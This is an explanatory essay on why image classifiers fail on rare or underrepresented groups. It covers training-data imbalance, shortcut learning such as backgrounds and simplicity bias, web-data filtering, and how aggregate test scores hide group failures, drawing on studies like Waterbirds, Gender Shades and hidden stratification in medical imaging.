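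In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues varied the proportions of men and women, or of age groups, in the training data. The performance gap between the sexes came mainly from those proportions, but the classifiers did best on the youngest patients whatever the mix of ages. Models sometimes even do better on rare categories than on common ones. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), models predicted patients' demographic categories from tissue slides, and their AUC was lower for the largest age groups than for the less frequent youngest and oldest ones.

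In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which groups need images of their own. They fine-tuned trained models, which means they continued the training on a smaller set of examples. For each pair of groups, they made 11 such sets, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100%. Leaving older patients out of a set of chest X-rays did not change accuracy on older patients. In a set of skin lesion images gathered from several sources, leaving out one source reduced accuracy on its images by almost 10%.

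Alloula and colleagues found that how much a group suffered correlated with how far it lay from the other group in the model's internal features. If older and younger patients' X-rays produce overlapping features, a weight learned from one group also works for the other. If the features are far apart, the weights that matter for one group barely change when the model trains on the other. The team proved a version of this for the case where only the last layer changes, but they describe their evidence that separation causes the effect as preliminary. They also checked three common explanations, none of which predicted which groups would suffer: whether a group had been rare in the original training data, whether the original model had done badly on it, and whether sick and healthy cases were unevenly balanced within it.

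The result may explain why a larger total number of images helped some of Rolf and colleagues' groups and not others. It does not show that a classifier can do without training images from a group, because the original models had already trained on random samples that included all the groups.

### Rare concepts in data from the web

Models like CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but many things rarely appear in them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal, object and scene, occurred in five training sets of between 3 million and 400 million pictures. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from these sets.

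The team then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them CLIP models and the rest image generators. Each tenfold increase in the number of training pictures of something, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000, went with about the same gain in accuracy in percentage points. The pattern held after the team removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test images, and also for models trained entirely on synthetic pictures.

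Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not be the only reason, since a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a teapot is from other kitchenware. The study is weaker evidence about cause than the X-ray experiments because it compares different concepts instead of changing the frequency of one.

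Later work looked at combinations, which, like dark skin in dim light, can be rare even when each part is common. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how well CLIP handles a new combination of objects can be predicted from how often each object appears on its own. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that how often the objects appear together also matters. CLIP's accuracy on synthetic pictures of two objects varied by 14 percentage points, and had a correlation of 0.97 with how much more often the two appeared together in the training data than chance would produce. Training data in which each object is common therefore helps, but does not fully make up for a rare combination.

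If rarity is the problem, a much larger collection should help most with rare things, and an experiment at Google DeepMind found that it did. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion captioned pictures. Both models used the same amount of computation, so the model with less data was trained on each picture ten times. The difference on ImageNet and other established tests was not significant. On a test of identifying where in the world a photograph of a household was taken, accuracy was 35.9% with the smaller collection and 41.7% with the larger one.

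### Equal scores and different behaviour

When the training data contain few images of some kind, many different rules for classifying those images fit the data about equally well, and chance can determine which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for this problem, in which the same training procedure could return many models that score equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but behave differently on other data.

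Researchers trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the images. On the ordinary test images, the models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

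The models also disagreed about individual pictures. Two picked at random gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test images. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. Part of that increase is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to differ. Copies of a larger model that was first trained on 300 million images disagreed less, on 6% of the ImageNet images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

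Two medical classifiers showed the same problem in conditions closer to the 2015 case. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on the kinds of camera used in training, but their performance varied significantly more on a kind absent from the training images. The accuracy of ten copies of a skin-disease classifier varied more on particular skin types than it did overall. Most of that variation could have been due to the small number of test images, but chance was a less likely explanation for type IV (*p* = 0.03), on a scale from I for the palest skin to VI for the darkest.

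A company that trains one classifier and checks only its average score could release one that does badly on dark skin, even though another classifier trained in the same way would have done better. Which rule a classifier learns is not entirely random, because training tends to favour cues that are easy to learn. With more training images of dark skin, fewer rules would fit all the images.

### Images lost to automatic filters

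Engineers who collect pictures from the web discard most of them before training, so a group can become scarce even if the web has plenty of pictures of it. A common method uses a CLIP model to score how similar each picture is to its caption and keeps the pairs above a threshold. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined which pictures this method removes from the pool behind DataComp, a comparison of ways to select training data. They ran the filter on 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%.

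Among pictures in which software found exactly one face, it classed 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removed a larger share of a group that was already smaller. The filter also kept fewer pictures of older women than of older men, fewer captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender", and fewer pages from non-Western countries. Wang and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP reduced cultural diversity even in a collection drawn from 100 billion pictures.

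For the gorilla error, however, the evidence suggests the opposite. Hong and colleagues sorted the faces by race and found that the filter kept Black faces at the highest rate, followed by Latino, white and Asian faces. Black faces were scarce because the pool contained few of them before filtering, when 66.8% of the faces were white. The race categories are uncertain, because the team assigned them by using CLIP to compare each face with reference portraits. The filter may also favour some groups because the websites that show them have better captions. Because the filter keeps groups at different rates, the size of a collection before filtering is a poor guide to how many pictures of a group a model will train on.

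### Photographs with too little light

Some photographs of dark-skinned people contain less information than others because the camera recorded too little light from the face. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured skin brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 in 127,319 photographs like those taken for police records or identity cards. The mean was 138.7 for African-American men and 188.3 for white men, although everyone sat in the same kind of indoor lighting. Very dark and very bright faces showed less variation in brightness, and so less detail.

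Lost detail made face-matching software more likely to mistake one person for another. With ArcFace, a widely used matching model, the rate of false matches between African-American women was 49% higher when both photographs were under-exposed than when both had medium exposure. For white men, the rate was 166% higher when both photographs were strongly over-exposed. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person instead of using one setting for everybody.

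In Chen and colleagues' terms, detail that the camera failed to record adds to noise. Taking a better-lit photograph can restore that detail, but adding more under-exposed ones will not. Exposure accounts for only part of the difference between groups in Wu and colleagues' results. Even at medium exposure, ArcFace's false-match rate for African-American women was about nine times that for white women. A commercial program tested on the same photographs had a rate for African-American women half that for white women, so much of the ninefold gap must come from ArcFace itself, including perhaps the faces it was trained on.

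Telling two people apart also takes much more detail than telling a person from a gorilla. People who saw Alciné's post easily recognised the mistake, so his concert photographs evidently contained enough information for the right label. If poor light contributed to the error, it probably did so by making his pictures unlike most training photographs of people. In that case, more training photographs of dark-skinned people in dim light could have helped.

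## How a cue that usually accompanies a class becomes the decision rule

A classifier can also learn the wrong rule for a class with thousands of training photographs. If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, the background predicts the label nearly as well as the animal does, or better. More photographs from the same sources would not help, because they would have the same backgrounds.

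### When the cue is the better evidence

Suppose half the photographs in a training set show waterbirds and half show landbirds (the numbers here are invented). The background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. The model can also classify birds by shape, but this is right for only 92% of the photographs because some birds are small or partly hidden. Within each class, shape errors are equally common on matching and misleading backgrounds.

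By Bayes' rule, the best classifier weights each signal by its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the signal is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The weights for the background and the shape are:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.92}{0.08} = 2.44$$

If the two signals agree, the classifier gives the label they both indicate. If they disagree, 2.94 outweighs 2.44, so the classifier always gives the label that matches the background. A count of 10,000 photographs leads to the same result:

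| | Shape read correctly | Shape misread |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 8,740 | 760 |
| Background misleads | 460 | 40 |

The background and the shape indicate different classes in 1,220 photographs, and the background is right in 760 of them. A classifier that follows the background labels 9,500 photographs correctly, compared with 9,200 for one that follows the shape. No rule based on these two signals is more accurate than following the background, so the unwanted rule is the correct solution to the training problem. But it mislabels all 500 photographs with a misleading background. If half the photographs in later use had such backgrounds, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the shape rule would still reach 92%.

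*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a type of linear model faces a trade-off between avoiding the cue and keeping the test loss low. Relying on the cue can therefore improve performance on data like the training data.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) reports an experiment with coloured digits that has the same structure as the bird example. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. Its colour, red or green, matches the label in 80% of the images in one part of the training set and 90% in the other. A network trained to minimise average loss scored 91.1% on the training images, but 23.7% on test images in which colour matched the label only 10% of the time. The same kind of network scored 73.0% when trained and tested on grey digits.

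If a model identifies the core feature more accurately, that feature can outweigh the accompanying cue. In the bird example, identifying shape correctly in 98% of photographs would give shape a weight of 3.89, more than the background's. But two independent cues that each match the label in 90% of photographs have a combined weight of 4.39, which is more than the shape's.

### Simplicity bias

People can usually tell a bird's class from its shape alone, so a network that recognized shapes as well as people do would hardly need the background. But networks rely on cues like the background even when the core feature alone would give perfect accuracy. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of the usual training procedures to learn simple rules first and not go on to learn more complex ones.

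Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Four standard network designs scored 100% on the combined images. The team then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Random digits reduced accuracy to chance, while random vehicles did not change the networks' output, so the networks had learned to use only the digit.

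To define simplicity exactly, Shah and colleagues also built datasets from lists of numbers. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the best boundary between the classes. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

In one of these datasets, the simple feature predicted 95% of the labels and each complex feature predicted all of them. Small networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. Networks trained with the simple feature included used only that feature and scored about 95%. The log-odds argument cannot explain this result, because the simple feature was the weaker evidence, and relying on it lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

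These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used such data because researchers had no general definition of a feature, which makes it hard to say how simple a feature of an ordinary photograph is. Shah and colleagues present the wider application as a conjecture.

### Gradient starvation

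A network might stop learning other features once the background predicts the label well, because each training step is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. Suppose *p* is 0.5 for a photograph of a bird at the start of training, and learning the background alone raises it to 0.99 (invented numbers). On that photograph, the steps for all other features, including the bird's shape, become 50 times smaller.

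*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues later gave it a formal definition. They call the network's response to the weaker of two features, at the end of training, *z*₂\*, and the strength of the other feature *s*₁. For a very wide network with two classes and two linked features, they proved under simplifying assumptions that:

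$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

The stronger the first feature is, the less the trained network responds to the second, even though the second is as informative as before.

An experiment with two classes of points on a plane illustrates the effect. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The points were then moved slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different network design and several standard techniques against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

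Pezeshki and colleagues tested this explanation on the coloured digits by adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the probabilities away from 1 and so preserves some of the gradient. Accuracy on the test images with mostly reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. On coloured images with no digit, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. But the one trained with the penalty had also learned the shapes. The 68.4% is somewhat inflated because the team used the test images to help choose the method's settings. The experiment still shows that the training images contained usable information about shape that ordinary training had left unused.

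Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. The network can get every move right by following the arrows. The book also contains the information needed to learn chess, but once the network follows the arrows, its loss is too low to drive further learning. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a network can keep using the cue even after it learns the core feature.

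### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one of the properties that make a feature easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They measured how much a network relied on the more available feature, then subtracted how much the statistically best classifier relied on it. Any remainder is due to availability, since the best classifier's reliance depends only on predictivity.

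In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time, an 18-layer network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle became larger relative to the square. With a large enough circle, it relied on the circle's colour too much even when the square's was the more reliable clue. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the main object does.

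Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background indicated it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy rose again when the team enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. These changes made the background harder to use without making it less predictive, which is good evidence that ease of use itself affects how much networks rely on the background.

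The network's design also contributes. In a simplified mathematical analysis, Hermann and colleagues found that a network without any non-linear step has no bias towards available features, but that adding one hidden layer with a standard non-linear function creates one. In their experiments, deeper networks had a larger bias.

Predictivity and availability are hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose when the cue matched the label more often. The paper also reports that landbirds are the more common class in the Waterbirds dataset, and that this imbalance acts as a further shortcut. A low score on waterbirds over land may therefore reflect the larger number of landbirds as well as the background.

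Texture is another cue that networks can easily use. Hermann and colleagues cite research from 2018 showing that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people mainly use shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

Part of this preference may depend on how much texture the test images contain. Tartaglini and colleagues (2022), whose experiment Hermann and colleagues describe, tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The texture covered both the shape and the background. As the researchers faded the background texture, the networks increasingly chose the label that matched the shape. A network's preference for texture therefore varies with the test images, and one test can't measure it.

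### A training step in numbers

A classifier with only two weights, one for the bird's shape and one for the background, can show how these effects combine (the numbers are again invented). The shape always indicates the right class, while the background does so in 95% of photographs. The background signal is three times as large because the background covers more of the picture. Both weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for every photograph.

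With a step size of 1, the first step raises the shape's weight by 0.5. It raises the background's weight by:

$$0.5 \times 3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35$$

The score for the correct label is now 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55 where the background matches, and 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55 where it misleads. If the other label has a score of 0, the probabilities are as follows:

| | Background matches | Background misleads |
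|---|---|---|
| Share of training photographs | 95% | 5% |
| Probability of correct label before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of correct label after the step | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Share of total loss after the step | 5% | 95% |

After one step, the classifier labels nearly all photographs by their background. The second step raises the shape's weight by only 0.06, and most of that increase comes from the 5% of photographs whose background doesn't match their class. More steps would correct this particular classifier, because it can label those photographs correctly only by giving the shape more weight than the background.

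A real network has millions of weights, so it can also reduce the loss on the exceptions by memorising each one from details peculiar to that photograph, while still labelling everything else by the background.

Theory supports the early part of this account. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that if enough photographs in a class share a cue, the cue's contribution to the network's output grows very quickly in the first steps of training. The output then nearly separates the photographs in the class that have the cue from those that don't. Murali and Puli (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, found that cues learned early in training by a network's first layers can harm its performance on new data, though they stress that not every cue is harmful. They also warn that engineers who watch only accuracy during training will miss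 the problem.

### Average-loss training on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested real networks on two image sets in which they knew the class and the cue for every image. They built the first, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The second, CelebA, is an existing collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the cue was gender, since few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%.

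The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each dataset to minimise average loss. They first used standard settings, then tried to prevent the network from fitting every training image, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early.

| Dataset and training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
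| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |

With standard settings, the networks labelled at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group, but did far worse on new images of the same kind. They failed to generalise, which can't be seen from the training loss. Pezeshki and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment ten times and got almost the same accuracy, averaging 94.6% overall and 40.4% in the worst group.

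Results with early stopping suggest that the network learns the background shortcut before it memorises the exceptions. After brief training, the Waterbirds network classified only 7% of the worst group correctly, close to the 0% that a rule based purely on the background would give. Longer training raised test accuracy on that group to 60.0%, so the network also learned something about the birds themselves, though much less than its perfect training score would suggest.

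A group in which a common cue misleads is necessarily rare, so in these datasets the effect of the cue is mixed with the effect of having few examples. With only 56 images, waterbirds on land might be hard to learn even without a misleading background. The experiments that changed the background's size and colour help to separate the two causes, because they improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background without adding photographs of them.

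### Memorised exceptions and model size

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the part of a network that memorises exceptions. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then switched off up to three of its channels, the units that each respond to one visual pattern. They chose the channels with the largest effect on each group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points in the groups with misleading backgrounds, but by at most about 2 points in the others. Test accuracy in the groups with misleading backgrounds stayed relatively stable, as expected if these channels store details of particular training images.

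But memorising explains only part of the errors in that experiment. On the training set, the network correctly labelled only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. Test accuracy on both groups was about 12 points lower. Most of the errors on these exceptions were therefore already present in training, unlike in the fully trained networks of Sagawa and colleagues.

Larger networks can memorise more, which might make them more dependent on cues. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested models of different sizes, giving small groups extra weight in the loss so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group in the test set, while the largest networks had an error of over 60%. Average error fell as size increased. Without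 the extra weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the finding does not extend to ordinary average-loss training.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the rule that leaves the fewest images to memorise. In the example of 10,000 bird photographs, a rule based on the background leaves 500 exceptions, while one based on the model's imperfect recognition of shape leaves 800. A model large enough to memorise either number would learn the background rule. A small model cannot memorise 500 photographs, so if they are given extra weight in training, it has to learn a rule that works for them too.

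Simulations with artificial data supported this explanation. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the exceptions were rare enough and the cue was informative enough relative to the core feature. When the team replaced the cue with noise or made all groups the same size, larger models did better.

### Shortcuts on easy tasks

If a model could read birds' shapes perfectly, a rule based on shape would classify every bird correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined why models still rely on the background in such cases. They studied tasks in which a linear rule based on the core feature labels every example correctly, while the cue is sometimes wrong. Neither the log-odds argument nor simplicity bias predicts a shortcut in these tasks. The researchers found two other causes, which they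 call geometric and statistical skews.

The geometric skew concerns how large a classifier's weights must be. When a linear classifier can fit all its training images, long training moves it towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images takes larger weights, probably because a larger set includes harder images. A classifier that uses only shape needs weights large enough to fit the whole training set. One that uses the background for most images needs its shape weights only for the few exceptions, so its weights can be smaller overall.

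They express this as a ratio *r*, the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by shape divided by the size needed to fit all images by shape. If the cue has a value of +1 or −1, its weight *w* in the final classifier satisfies:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When exceptions are very rare, *r* is close to 0 and *w* must be close to or above 1. In an invented example where *r* is 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6. Changing the background from matching to misleading then lowers the score for the correct label by at least 1.2, which is enough to mislabel an image that the classifier had labelled correctly with a margin of 1. When the background matches no more often than chance, there are as many exceptions as other images, so *r* is close to 1 and the upper limit forces *w* towards 0.

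The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. As in the two-weight example, the first steps give the cue a large weight, and later steps remove it very slowly because the gradients have become small. If the cue matches the label in a share *p* of the training images, the ratio of its contribution to that of the core feature after training time *t* is at most proportional to:

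$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

The numerator is the cue's log-odds, the same quantity as in the Bayes calculation. The denominator grows so slowly that halving this limit requires increasing the training time from 1,000 units to a million.

To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the first copy until its images outnumbered the others by ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information and did not change the size of the weights needed to fit the data. Networks trained with the duplicates still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and small photographs. Near-duplicate pictures of cows on grass could therefore strengthen a shortcut without adding variety to the training set.

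Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear models learn no shortcut on these tasks when both skews are absent. The proof does not cover deep networks and real photographs, where they expect other causes as well. One of their experiments shows such a cause. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test photographs were green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

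### Associations in captioned images from the web

Nobody chooses the cues in the huge datasets used to train models like CLIP, so researchers have to measure them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labeled the people in that dataset and counted how often men and women appeared with each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, it took the pictures that showed people of only one gender and calculated the share that showed women. It then measured how much more closely CLIP models trained on the dataset associated the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men.

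The two measures were closely related. The counts accounted for 71% of the word-to-word variation in one CLIP model's gender bias when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 57% when they came from a separate set of artificial faces. The team also used two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related dataset, to generate pictures of people for each word. The counts accounted for about 64% of the variation in how often those pictures showed women.

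A simple count of which things appear together in the training data can predict about 60–70% of this bias. The rest may come from less direct associations or from training itself. The team did not retrain a model on altered counts, so this correlation is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that changes the data.

The team also looked at captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole dataset, people labelled as Black 51% more often and people labelled as Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. The attempt to predict racial bias from the counts was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

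### A task in which imbalance helped

Training on equal numbers of examples in which a cue matches the label and examples in which it misleads can make a network perform worse, even though this should help if the cue does harm by matching too often. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found this in one task. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They trained each network 30 times from different random starts. They counted a run as successful if, at some point in training, the network correctly labelled all 2,048 test lists in which the cue gave the wrong answer.

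| Share of training lists in which the cue is right | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

(The one-layer network has one attention head, a unit that selects which inputs to combine, and the two-layer network has two.)

Chou and Hoang's explanation begins like gradient starvation. The network learns the cue, and the gradients from matching examples almost disappear. The exceptions then supply most of the gradient, just as they supplied most of the loss in the two-weight example. In the two-layer network at 90%, their gradient was about 17 times that of the matching examples. Chou and Hoang suggest that this gradient leads a network with enough capacity to replace the cue with the true rule, while a one-layer network keeps relying on the cue. They have not tested this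 explanation by intervening in training.

Imbalance may not help in the same way with photographs. At 90%, the training set contained about 1,600 exceptions, probably too many for such a small network to memorise easily. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, and a ResNet-50 memorised them all. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, they no longer produce the large gradients that the explanation depends on.

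With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs still succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later lost the true rule. In one of the four tasks that Chou and Hoang tried, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network.

The difficulty of the true rule may matter most. A network must learn to add five numbers from scratch, and learning the cue first may help it do so. An image network pretrained on ImageNet, by contrast, starts with features that respond to birds. When Chou and Hoang made their task easier by using only the numbers 0 to 10, the two-layer network with two attention heads succeeded in all ten runs with balanced data.

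## Why a high test score can hide the rule

The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds labelled 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the group where it was least accurate. A high average can hide this failure because the group makes up a small part of the test set. If the test set contains few or no images of the group, even scoring the group separately may not reveal the problem. If engineers draw the test set from the same source as the training data, a shortcut that works on the training images also works on the test images, which leads to a high score.

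### How little a small group changes the average

Aggregate accuracy, *A*, is the average of the groups' accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the test set:

$$A = \sum_g s_g A_g$$

*s*<sub>g</sub> is the share of test images that belong to group *g*, and *A*<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on that group. Suppose a test set of 100,000 images includes 300 of dark-skinned people in dim light (all the numbers in this example are invented). The classifier labels 80% of these correctly and 97% of the rest:

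$$0.003 \times 0.80 + 0.997 \times 0.97 = 0.9695$$

The classifier's overall accuracy on the 100,000 test images is 96.95%. It would be 97.00% if the classifier did as well on the group of 300 images as on the others, and 96.71% if it got all 300 wrong. Drawing another 100,000 test images at random would typically change the overall accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, so nobody could tell the group's poor accuracy from chance variation using that figure alone. Checking a random sample of the errors would not help much either, because only 60 of the 3,051 errors, about one in 50, are in the group.

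Choosing between models by their aggregate accuracy can make the problem worse. Suppose a new version of the classifier scores 97.1% on the common images and 60% on the 300 rare ones. It makes about 100 fewer errors than the old version on the common images and 60 more on the rare ones, so its aggregate accuracy rises to 96.99%. An engineer who looked only at aggregate accuracy would release the new version.

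In this example, the test set contains enough images to expose the problem. Chance would rarely move the measured accuracy on 300 images by more than about five points, and the gap between 80% and 97% is much larger. But someone has to think of the group, label its images and score them separately.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three had published accuracy figures for this task or described the training data.

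The researchers first examined two existing test collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the team counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table shows the error rates from April and May 2017.

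| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the portraits but at least 61% of each service's errors. Scoring the services by skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but it made almost no errors on the men and misclassified about a third of the women.

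The overall rates also depend on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a collection the US government designed to be geographically diverse, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's classifier had kept its error rate for each of the four groups on IJB-A, its overall error would have been about 5% by the weighted-average formula, less than half the 12.1% in the table.

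Picture quality is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps, although the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no other group had a rate above 5.7%. This result does not show which rule the services followed, but Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may have gone together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

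Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The gap between the best and worst groups was down to 1.5 points for Microsoft and 3.6 for Face++, but was still 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%, but their rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%.

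In its own repeat of the test, IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the labels its classifier assigned with more than 99% confidence. Leaving out the less certain cases removes many of the hardest images, so even a score for the relevant group can be misleading.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but in medicine the groups that matter may not appear in the records. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers tumours that look different and need different treatment.

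Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a widely used type of model noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist's team then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The model's AUC, which measures how reliably it scores sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

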